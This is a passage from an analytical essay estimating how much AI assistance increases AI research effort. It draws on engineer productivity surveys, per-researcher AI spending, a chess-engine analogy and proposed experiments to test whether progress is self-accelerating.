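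Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since its coding assistant came out in February 2025, and 9 percent compounded 16 times is a fourfold gain. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated. A wider survey of technical workers found that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

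The threshold may also be too low. If dividing growth rates overstates the return for AI almost threefold, as it did for Stockfish, each point would have to add about 45 percent to research effort rather than 15. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. In a chart from OpenAI that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, that would be $150,000, about what employing a full-time chess programmer would cost.

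This spending blurs the line between buying computers and adding researchers, which was clear in chess. A sponsor in 1985 could buy more processors at once but could not quickly find more people able to write a world-class engine. If AI systems can do part of a researcher's job, a company can buy research labour without hiring anybody, and a surge in investment could raise effort faster than staff numbers grow. It is uncertain how much useful research the money buys. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but the capability index stayed on its earlier trend.

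Two of the paper's authors commented on it for METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. They called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the speed of progress as a warning. In its model, progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and it can start to feed on itself before any acceleration is visible. Sharing improvements between organizations can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single organization is, so a measurement inside one company might miss the change.

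Neither the index nor this calculation isolates the effect of funding. The index rose while funding, methods and AI assistance were all changing. The calculation estimates what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, not what happens when they surge, and its productivity figures come from years when budgets were also soaring. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer, in which an AI company randomly assigns its research teams different amounts of labour and computing and compares their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose reducing the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.
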